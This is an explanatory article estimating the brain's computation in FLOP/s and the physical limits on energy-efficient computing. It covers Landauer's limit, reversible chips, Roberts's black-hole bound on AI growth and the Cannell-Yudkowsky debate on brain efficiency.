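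Carlsmith also describes a comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano between the brain and Nvidia's V100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Christiano roughly estimates that the V100 moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain. If the brain compares no better with the V100 in computation than in communication, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be enough to match it. But at one byte per synapse, storing what the brain stores would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Carlsmith did not check either communication estimate in detail and gives them little weight.

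### From 10¹² to 10²¹

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and he found no consensus among experts.

The right-hand column below shows the 1.4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s of a megawatt of H100s divided by each estimate. This calculation counts every operation in the estimates as one FLOP and leaves out memory and cooling.

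| Estimate | Operations per second | Brain-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, energy and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 140 to 140,000 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 14 to 140,000 |
| Retina, Moravec's count | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 1,400 to 1.4 million |
| Retina, neural network models | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 0.014 to 140 |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ | 5 to 140,000 |
| Communication, from TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ | 5 to 140 |
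| Energy limit, ordinary 8-bit FLOPs | at most 10²¹ | at least 0.0014 |

If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a megawatt of H100s supports about 1,400 brain-equivalents, and the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the chip. If it takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the H100 is nearly three times as efficient as the brain.

Part of the spread in estimates comes from uncertainty about the biology. Estimates of the average firing rate have ranged from 0.1 to more than 100 spikes per second, although the brain's energy supply rules out the higher rates. A bigger problem is deciding how much biological detail matters. Carlsmith's summary cites 4×10²⁹ FLOP/s for simulating the brain's molecules in real time and 10⁴³ FLOP/s for capturing the random behaviour of single molecules. Even at the level of neurons, one group needed a large network to predict the output of a single detailed model cell, and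 the same approach would take 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

A more detailed model of a system can also lead to a large overestimate of how much computation it does. A V100 GPU has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors, each of which can switch about 10⁹ times per second. An investigator who didn't know how the chip worked might count each switch as one FLOP and conclude that it performed 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The real figure is 200,000 times lower. Neuroscientists could be making the same mistake when they estimate how much computation synapses do.

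Some of the disagreement is about how many FLOP to count per spike. The mechanistic method and the TEPS comparison both count spikes arriving at synapses and get similar numbers, but the mechanistic method uses 1 to 100 FLOP per spike and the TEPS comparison uses 500 to 600.

### The case for a lower figure

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) revises Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate downwards and concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. It lowers the estimate of spikes reaching synapses to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second and allows one FLOP for each. It then argues for a further reduction of perhaps 100-fold, because a program written for silicon wouldn't have to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop needs vastly less computation to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

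An update from December 2025 adds an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to emulate it perfectly struggled to do so at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, but playable emulators ran on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Giving up perfect accuracy therefore reduced the processor speed needed by a factor of about a hundred.

This supports the general idea better than it supports the factor of 100, which the post admits it doesn't justify. The people who wrote the fast imitations knew which of the console's functions the games relied on, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what neurons must do to produce thought.

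### Why none of these figures is a minimum

All of Carlsmith's methods are meant to estimate an amount of computation that would be enough to match the brain. The minimum might be far lower, just as a bridge that can be copied with 100,000 bricks might need far fewer with a better design.

The brain has features that a designed mind could do without. Evolution had to build it from living cells, fit it inside a skull, and store the instructions for building it in a genome. Many neurons seem to do the same job, perhaps to average out their errors. Wärnberg and Kumar, cited by Carlsmith, suggest that about ten variables describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. If so, a model of those variables might need far fewer operations than a model of every cell.

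The figures also assume software that nobody has written, and they exclude the computation needed for training. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

The minimum computation needed to match a person is probably further below the brain's for some tasks than for others. Christiano has pointed out that a program can play chess better than any person with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. He thinks a system designed for science could possibly outdo human scientists with no more computing power than a crow's brain. But he also expects that some tasks use most of the brain and that the brain does them about as efficiently as possible. A machine that had to do everything a person can would need enough computation for those tasks, but one built only for research might not.

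## What physics allows per joule

Neurons and transistors use more energy per operation than physics requires. The minimum depends mainly on how much information the operation destroys, because destroying information releases heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out this minimum in 1961.

### Deriving Landauer's limit

A stored bit is a physical object with two possible states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. To erase the bit, a machine puts it into one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before, so its earlier state can no longer be read from it.

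The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, however, so the difference must remain somewhere. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a machine that copies the difference into another of its bits has moved the information without erasing it. If the difference instead goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

Entropy puts a number on this. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of

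S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, and the surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2

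At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this comes to

1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules per bit

One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5×10²⁰ erasures, and one megawatt for 3.5×10²⁶ erasures per second.

The minimum energy per bit erasure is slightly higher at body temperature, so a brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7×10²¹ erasures per second. Sandberg's larger figure comes from a minimum of 1.3×10⁻²¹ joules, which is too low by a factor of 2.3. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2 in the formula instead of the natural logarithm gives that value, which may be how the error happened.

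Physics would limit a megawatt to fifty thousand brain-equivalents if each one needed 7×10²¹ bit erasures per second. Sandberg estimates one lost bit per spike, which gives only about 10¹¹ erasures per second. At that rate, Landauer's limit would allow 3.5×10¹⁵ brain-equivalents per megawatt.

Experimenters first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012. In 2016, others flipped a tiny magnetic bit using 4.2×10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, less than 1.5 times the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Most physicists accept the limit, though a few philosophers of physics consider the usual derivations circular.

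### Which operations erase information

The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that every logical operation must release about this much heat. Landauer showed that the minimum applies only to operations that lose information. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses no information, because the input can be worked out from the output.

Addition loses information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4, where the 4 could also have come from 1 + 3. The logical operation AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, also loses information, because three different pairs of inputs produce a 0. If all four pairs are equally likely, each AND loses about 1.2 bits on average. Ordinary processors consist largely of such operations.

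### Why reliable and fast operation costs more

Heat makes electrons and atoms jostle, and occasionally the jostling flips a bit by accident. If flipping it takes an energy E, the chance of an accident is roughly

p = e^(−E/kT)

Setting E to Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, gives p = ½, so a signal that weak is no better than a coin toss. Rearranging the formula gives the energy needed for a chosen error rate:

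E = kT ln 2 × log₂(1/p)

The transistors of a V100 chip can together switch about 2×10¹⁹ times a second. For the chip to make only one accidental error a year, the probability of an error in each switch has to be about 1.6×10⁻²⁷. That requires 2.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, which is 89 times Landauer's minimum.

Real transistors use far more energy than the physical minimum. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times the minimum. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) gives 10⁻¹⁶ joules for one logical operation in a 5-nanometre transistor, about 35,000 times the minimum. Thermal noise explains only a factor of about 90. Much of the rest goes to charging wires and to safety margins, which are needed because a chip's billions of transistors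 vary slightly.

A conventional chip turns all of a signal's energy into heat each time it discards the signal. Landauer's argument does not require this waste. A machine could in principle use strong, reliable signals, recover most of their energy afterwards, and dissipate the Landauer minimum only for the bits it erased.

Erasing a bit requires as little as kT ln 2 of work only if the erasure takes unlimited time. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit in a finite time takes extra work, inversely proportional to that time.

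### What cooling gains and costs

Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of its value at 300 kelvin. But a computer on Earth needs a refrigerator to stay that cold, and the refrigerator uses energy too. Even a perfect one that removes heat Q at temperature T and releases it at 300 kelvin needs

work = Q × (300 − T)/T

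Adding the computer's own Q gives a total of Q × 300/T. If Q is Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, the T cancels and the total is k × 300 × ln 2, the minimum at room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator therefore doesn't lower the minimum total energy, and a real one raises it. Cooling can still save energy overall if it reduces a chip's other losses, for example by making superconducting wires possible.

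A computer in space could stay cold without a refrigerator, but it would have to radiate its heat away, and cold surfaces radiate weakly. Radiating a megawatt takes about 2,200 square metres of ideal radiator at 300 kelvin. At 30 kelvin, where Landauer's minimum is ten times lower, it takes about 22 square kilometres.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered building a computer that kept a record of every step, so that it never lost information. He gave up because the records would soon fill the memory. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem. In his method, the computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps the records. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which destroys no information, and runs the calculation backwards. Each backward step undoes one record, until only the input and the answer are left.

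Such a computer is built from reversible operations. Lloyd describes one called the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. No information is lost, because the first two bits don't change and applying the gate again restores the third. Combinations of these gates can perform any logical calculation.

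Running a calculation forwards and then backwards takes twice as long as running it normally, according to Quanta Magazine, but Bennett showed in 1989 that using slightly more memory can greatly reduce the extra time. Reversible circuits are also larger than ordinary ones. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and counts the extra wires, the unwanted outputs and the steps needed to undo them. This overhead can outweigh the energy saved, so the tool compares the two for each circuit.

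Reversible logic saves no energy if the hardware still throws its signals away. A conventional switch that charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V wastes ½CV², however slowly it runs. As Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, explain, an adiabatic circuit avoids most of this waste by raising the voltage gradually and later letting the charge flow back to the supply. If the rise lasts a time T and the circuit has resistance R, charging the wire wastes

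(2RC/T) × ½CV²

When T is 100 times RC, the loss is 2 per cent of the conventional one. However, the charge can return only along a conducting path, and *RENESIS* points out that this path exists only if the circuit undoes its computation. Energy recovery therefore needs reversible logic as well as a power supply that changes voltage slowly.

### More chips, each running more slowly

Because the waste per operation is proportional to speed, a reversible chip at half speed uses half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power. Two of them do the work of one fast chip on half the power. With the power supply fixed and every chip slowed to fit it, total computation follows

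computation ∝ √(power × number of chips)

Running a hundred times as many chips at a tenth of the speed would therefore produce ten times as much computation from the same megawatt.

Slowing reversible chips down to save energy means buying more of them to do the same work. Suppose that a reversible chip at full speed matched the H100 in price, performance and power use. It would cost $30,000, plus about $3,000 for five years of electricity. Doing the same work with two chips at half speed would cost $60,000 for the chips and $1,500 for electricity. At those prices, buyers would slow the chips down only if they couldn't get more electricity. Reversible computing is more attractive if chips become much cheaper relative to electricity.

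It also suits many copies of a mind better than one very fast mind, because each chip runs slowly. Quanta Magazine describes AI as a promising use because its calculations divide well among processors.

Running a computer faster seems unavoidably to release more heat per operation. Early theorists imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, which would coast through a calculation without using energy. Bennett showed that even the gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' motion within about a hundred collisions. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves a general version of the problem. Any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings has to correct the errors those surroundings cause, and the least heat it must release per operation rises in proportion to its speed.

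Earley also worked out how this affects large machines. Heat leaves through the surface, so the computation an irreversible machine can do grows with the square of its radius, while a reversible machine's grows with the radius to the power of 2.5. If both become 100 times wider, the irreversible one can do 10,000 times as much computation and the reversible one 100,000 times as much, although each part of the reversible machine has to run at a tenth of its former speed.

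Landauer's limit applies again when a computer corrects errors, because a random error adds unwanted information that must be erased. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that an error rate of ε per step adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits to erase per step. For one error in a million steps, that is 2×10⁻⁵ bits per step, so a megawatt could support at most about 1.7×10³¹ steps per second. This is 50,000 times the number possible if every step erased one bit, and the limit rises as hardware errors become rarer.

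### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, but they did not save enough energy to be useful. The best-known recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded.

In May, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company Vaire expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, a claim nobody had independently verified. When Vaire tested its Ice River chip in August 2025, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* in Science News. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own energy-recycling power supply.

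Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is conventional energy use divided by the chip's own, the adding circuit saves 29 per cent, which fits the August result, and the capacitors, which compute nothing, save 44 per cent. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and put more of its effort into the power supply. Ice River therefore shows that a chip can recover energy while computing, but it is far from showing that an AI processor could.

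Simulations show larger savings. Łukowski and colleagues simulated adiabatic circuits in a 16-nanometre process and found that, at lower speeds and higher voltages, they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional circuits. The largest circuit they describe uses 190 transistors to compare two 4-bit numbers.

They also found losses that slower operation does not remove. The transistor that returns charge to the supply switches off below a certain voltage, which strands the remaining charge. More complicated gates trap additional charge between their transistors. Each gate also produces both its result and the inverse, so one output charges on every cycle even when the data stay the same, whereas a conventional gate uses switching energy only when its output changes.

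*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a circuit with superconducting inductors that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. A real device that did this would use a thirtieth as much energy as one that recycled nothing, not counting the energy needed to keep the superconductors cold.

None of these circuits comes near Landauer's limit. At the setting that best balances speed and energy, the simplest gate that Łukowski and colleagues simulated uses at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle, over 30,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. So far, reversible designs have reduced the energy that electronics ordinarily waste. They would have to improve by several more orders of magnitude before avoiding erasure made a measurable difference.

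### Limits on speed and memory

Other physical limits apply even to a computer that erases nothing. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, gives the shortest time in which a system with average energy E can change into a clearly different state. It implies that

operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ ≈ 6×10³³ × E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is in joules. This E is energy that the machine contains, which it can use again and again, and not energy that it consumes. To perform 3.5×10²⁶ operations per second, the number of erasures a megawatt pays for, the machine's moving parts would need to contain only 6×10⁻⁸ joules. A one-megawatt supply delivers that in less than a ten-trillionth of a second.

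Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits per second. This estimate, known as Bremermann's limit, is older than the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which gives a limit four times as high for the same mass.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

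2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For an object with the mass and size of a brain, this is about 2.5×10⁴² bits. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁵ synapses would take 8×10¹⁵ bits.

Lloyd used limits like these to describe a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were converted to energy for computing, it could perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second and store about 10³¹ bits. Its contents, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion, would be at 600 million kelvin. Removing its errors would take a flow of 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum speed by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for serial work. Even the larger reduction would leave more than 10⁴¹ operations per second.

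Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations per second. With a megawatt of power, it could reach that speed only if it erased at most one bit per 3×10¹³ operations, so Landauer's limit would hold it to a much lower speed than the Margolus–Levitin theorem would.

A server with eight H100 chips draws 10 kilowatts, weighs 130 kilograms and occupies 0.15 cubic metres (Roberts, *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*). One megawatt runs 100 of these servers, which together weigh 13 tonnes and occupy 15 cubic metres. The table shows how far this hardware is from the limits for its mass and size.

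| Quantity | The one-megawatt machine | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, by Bremermann's limit | 8×10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2×10⁵⁴ bits per second |
| Speed, by the Margolus–Levitin theorem | 8×10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 7×10⁵⁴ operations per second |
| Memory on the chips, by the Bekenstein bound | 5×10¹⁴ bits | 5×10⁴⁷ bits |
| Mass in that volume before it becomes a black hole | 1.3×10⁴ kg | 10²⁷ kg |

A FLOP involves many operations on single bits, but even at 10,000 per FLOP, the machine would be more than 30 orders of magnitude below both speed limits.

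### Would a runaway computer become a black hole?

Dan Roberts, a physicist and AI researcher, estimates that a collection of about 10³⁷ GPUs would collapse into a black hole. This is his answer to people who fear an all-powerful AI, who he thinks imagine a computer that can grow without limit.

His argument compares the radius of a pile of servers with the pile's Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and M is the pile's mass. A mass becomes a black hole if it fits inside its Schwarzschild radius. That radius grows in proportion to the number of servers, while the pile's own radius, at constant density, grows only with the cube root of the number, so a large enough pile would become a black hole.

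The numbers in his essay support the estimate. His servers have a density of about 870 kilograms per cubic metre. At that density, the two radii are equal at 4.3×10¹¹ metres, nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The pile would contain 1.8×10³⁷ GPUs and have a mass of 2.9×10³⁸ kilograms, about 150 million times that of the Sun.

Real servers could not keep their density in a pile of that size, because their own gravity would crush them. Nothing known can support a cold body of more than about three solar masses against its own gravity, which would limit the number of GPUs in one place to roughly 4×10²⁹. That is still a very large number, but it is about 50 million times lower than his estimate.

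Energy would run out long before the pile collapsed into a black hole. At 10 kilowatts each, the servers in Roberts's pile would need 2×10⁴⁰ watts, the output of almost 60 trillion Suns, and the Milky Way has only a few hundred billion stars. A builder could also avoid the collapse by spacing the computers out, though communication between them would be slower. The black-hole limit therefore restricts how much computing fits into one region but not the total amount that can exist.

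The limit also wouldn't keep machines near the human level. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, 1.8×10³⁷ GPUs of the H100's speed would match about 1.8×10³⁷ brains, or 2×10²⁷ for every person alive. Roberts concedes much of this. He doubts anyone expects 10³⁷ GPUs to exist, and he asks whether any feared ability would be possible with 10³⁷ of them but not with 10³⁶. He thinks physical limits probably don't matter in practice to someone who regards AI as a powerful technology, and that they matter mainly as an answer to people who imagine an infinitely powerful god.

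He is right that self-improvement must stop somewhere. But a one-megawatt machine contains 800 of these GPUs, so it could grow by a factor of 10²⁶ before reaching the lower of the two gravitational limits.

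## Whether the brain is close to the practical limit

Physics allows computers far more efficient than brains or present chips, but most ways to build them are exotic or untried. At the brain's efficiency, a megawatt supports 50,000 brain-equivalents. That is a ceiling only if no practical machine can be much more efficient than the brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, claimed in late 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, a graphics and machine-learning programmer, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size. A megawatt can power about 50,000 human brains. If hardware could reach the limit, the same megawatt would run about 25 billion brain-equivalents on Yudkowsky's estimate and at most about half a million on Cannell's.

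### A gap of half a million

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the brain wastes energy. Yudkowsky says that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier, may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but it has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve, under strong selection pressure because all metabolism depends on it. Brains are much younger. He attributes their waste to neurons having to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) back across every stretch of their membranes after each spike. He expects the brain's software to be less than 1 per cent efficient too, since general intelligence is younger still.

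Yudkowsky doesn't show how he reached half a million, but the brain's energy use per synaptic signal gives a way to check it. Cannell assumes a 10-watt brain with about 2×10¹⁴ synapses, each of which handles a signal every two seconds or so:

10 W ÷ 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second = 10⁻¹³ joules per operation

Dividing by half a million leaves 2×10⁻¹⁹ joules, enough to erase 70 bits at Landauer's limit. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore about right physically if one synaptic operation has to erase about 70 bits.

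People often round his claim up to a factor of a million, which leaves 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 0.6 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules). That is about 35 times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which is 0.018 eV at room temperature, so someone who thinks about physical limits sees nothing that forbids it. Cannell objects that 0.6 eV is less than an ordinary computer needs for one reliable switch, and that a synapse has to store a value, multiply by it and pass the result on.

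### Cannell's energy budget

Cannell estimates the minimum energy a conventional machine would need to do what the brain does. He calls a machine conventional if it dissipates the energy of each signal after using it, as both chips and neurons do.

The formula for accidental flips gives an error rate of about 2% for a 0.1 eV signal and about one in 6×10¹⁶ for a 1 eV signal. Cannell uses about 1 eV as the energy needed for a fast, reliable bit, which is more than 50 times Landauer's limit.

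He treats a synapse as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. The result is a flow of ions into the next neuron. Ions cross the membrane partly at random, so a flow of N ions varies by roughly √N, and the neuron can distinguish only about √N levels. The precision in bits is then

bits ≈ ½ log₂ N

Eight bits of precision require about 65,000 ions, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At the brain's low voltage, that takes roughly 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, per multiplication. He allows up to ten multiplications for each synaptic signal, so the brain would do 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, using 0.1 to 1 watt.

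The estimate matches measurements of how many ions cross the membrane during a typical signal. It also offers a different explanation for the pumping that Yudkowsky considers wasteful: a synapse that used fewer ions would be less precise.

But the calculation is very sensitive to the choice of eight bits. Each extra bit of precision needs four times as many ions, so a five-bit synapse would need only about 1,000, a sixty-fourth as many as an eight-bit one. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at around five bits, along with research suggesting that artificial neural networks need five to eight bits per connection to learn well. He argues that synapses vary in size and that the few precise ones use most of the energy. That is plausible, but his minimum then depends on how many very precise synapses a mind needs.

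The last item in the budget is wiring. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. If a bit loses 1 eV at every tile, it loses about 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). With lower voltages and elaborate error correction, he puts the figure at 10. His numbers imply about a billion metres of wiring in the brain, carrying an average of 10 bits per second:

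10⁹ m × 10 bits/s × 10⁻¹⁰ J per bit per metre = 1 W

The lower figure gives 0.1 watts. Computation and wiring together therefore need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, and the brain uses 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times as much. Levy and Calvert's figure of 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex fits his budget well, but their 3.5 watts for communication is several times his minimum.

Cannell thinks a larger gain would require a smaller brain, because shorter wires waste less energy. He estimates that a machine as capable as the brain could be about ten times narrower, and at the very most a hundred times. He sees heat as the obstacle. The brain's surface would settle at about 90 °C if it could cool only by radiating its 10 watts, and at about 900 °C if the same power came from a brain a tenth as wide. These temperatures overstate the problem, because blood cools the brain, liquid can cool a chip,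 and a smaller machine with shorter wires would also produce less heat, but removing heat still becomes harder as a machine shrinks.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell also argues that if the brain were a million times worse than the limit, chips should have overtaken it long before manufacturers ran out of ways to shrink transistors. Yet miniaturisation is nearly finished, he says, and the brain is still ahead. This gives some reason to doubt that ordinary chips will improve a millionfold. But whether the brain is still ahead depends on how much computation it does, and by the lowest estimates of that amount, the H100 has already overtaken it.

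### The minimum for one multiplication

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply to Cannell, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil accepts Landauer's limit but disputes almost everything Cannell adds to it.

DaemonicSigil points out that no physical law requires a machine to waste the energy of the strong signals it uses for reliability, because the machine could recover most of that energy. Cannell cites a paper by the reversible-computing researcher Michael Frank for the higher figure, but Frank makes the same point as DaemonicSigil in a later section of that paper.

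A multiplication also doesn't have to use 100,000 ions. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers erases only 16 bits, even if it discards both numbers afterwards. At 0.02 eV per bit, that is at most 0.32 eV, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV. DaemonicSigil also considers whether the brain needs the randomness of its ions. If it does, the randomness would save energy, because taking a random bit from the surroundings is the reverse of erasing one.

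Cannell called the 0.32 eV figure "nonsense" because it ignores how engineers build multipliers. Current designs erase about 500 bits of intermediate results and need wires to connect their parts. The table compares the energy per multiplication under each set of assumptions. The first row is the brain's total power divided by its operations per second, and the other rows leave out wiring.

| Assumption | Energy per operation | Improvement on the brain |
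|---|---|---|
| The brain, 10 W and 10¹⁴ operations per second | 620,000 eV | none |
| Cannell's 8-bit analogue synapse | 6,000 eV | 100 times |
| Digital multiplier, 500 erasures at 1 eV | 500 eV | 1,200 times |
| Digital multiplier, 500 erasures at Landauer's limit | 9 eV | 70,000 times |
| DaemonicSigil's multiplier, 16 erasures at Landauer's limit | 0.3 eV | 2 million times |

A half-millionfold improvement would leave 1.2 eV per operation, which falls between the last two rows. To reach that, a multiplier would have to be largely reversible, recovering most of its signal energy and avoiding the erasure of most of its intermediate results. Yudkowsky's number is reasonable for the best machine that physics allows but far too high for a conventional one. The digital multiplier in the third row appears to use less energy than Cannell's synapse, but Cannell also counts the wire segments between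 the multiplier's transistors, and he estimates that digital circuits become the better choice at around eight bits.

Much of the argument was about what "thermodynamic limit" meant. DaemonicSigil accused Cannell of a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under attack. The claim about thermodynamics sounds almost as certain as mathematics, but Cannell's arguments for it concern what engineers find practical. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers and that reversible or quantum machines could be more efficient. After another commenter said his shorthand misled readers, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

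The two of them still disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant. His words were "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", which suggests the physical limit. Cannell thinks he meant the limit for conventional machines, because it would be odd to complain about ion pumping when comparing the brain with a superconducting or optical computer.

Cannell also denied that his argument required the brain to be near the limit for every possible technology. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who warns that a coming nuclear test will set fire to the atmosphere. Answering that warning requires showing that this bomb won't do it, not that no future technology could. Similarly, he wanted to show that an AI on ordinary hardware could not quickly become a million times more efficient. That defence works for a forecast about the next few years, but it does not make the brain's efficiency a permanent limit.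 At the time, he dismissed reversible computing as roughly one researcher and some graduate students. Vaire's test chip, which recovers part of its energy while computing, has since made that description out of date.

### The minimum for a wire

Cannell's position changed most on wiring, the most technical part of the dispute. Moving a bit does not erase it, so physics sets no minimum energy per millimetre. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using any energy.

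Cannell acknowledged two exceptions in *Brain Efficiency*, light and superconducting wires, but considered both impractical inside a chip. The wavelength of light is about a thousand times too long for the spaces between transistors, and superconductors need to be cold. DaemonicSigil accepted the objection to light but not to superconductors, because some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

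In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who writes about AI, rejects the model of an ordinary metal wire as a row of tiles that copy a bit from one to the next. Suppose a transistor takes a tenth of a nanosecond to raise the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. The change travels at a large fraction of the speed of light and crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire at once. Neighbouring pieces of the wire never hold different bits, so Landauer's argument about merging different states doesn't apply to them.

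Real chips nevertheless lose about as much energy in their wires as Cannell's model predicts. Byrnes explains this with the standard formula for charging a wire. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 9×10⁻¹⁴ farads per millimetre, and transistors need about half a volt to switch reliably. If only every second bit requires a change of voltage on average, the loss is about

½ × 9×10⁻¹⁴ F × (0.5 V)² ≈ 1.1×10⁻¹⁴ J, or 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

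This is close to Cannell's lower figure of 10, but here the loss comes from the transistor. The wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, well above its electrical noise, but engineers use 500 millivolts because the transistor at the far end needs it. Because the formula squares the voltage, this raises the energy use by a factor of (500 ÷ 0.7)², or about half a million. This factor applies only to the wires, and it matches Yudkowsky's number by coincidence.

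Byrnes lists several ways to remove the mismatch. Tiny converters could raise the voltage just before each transistor, for example by making one block of material squeeze another that turns pressure into voltage. A mechanical switch with a charge of hundreds of electrons would respond to a much lower voltage than a transistor does. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these ideas, but that doesn't show that billions of such parts can be put on a chip cheaply and reliably, and Byrnes isn't "holding [his] breath". He calls a millionfold reduction in wiring losses very hard but not impossible.

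His post came out of a prize contest for checking Cannell's technical claims. The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, announced the results in July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments, and Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr each won 150 dollars, partly paid by Cannell. The prizes were for new and substantial technical arguments, and the organiser described himself as a layman, so winning did not mean that experts had judged an argument correct.

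The most concrete test was Erdil's idea. He asked whether a long data cable could beat Cannell's figure, and doubted that it would. spxtr did the calculation for 100 metres of a rigid coaxial cable, the type that radio engineers use. With one watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, about 90 per cent of the power turns into heat on the way. What arrives is still so far above the thermal noise that the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the heat by the bits and the length gives

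0.9 W ÷ (1.6×10¹¹ bits/s × 10⁵ mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

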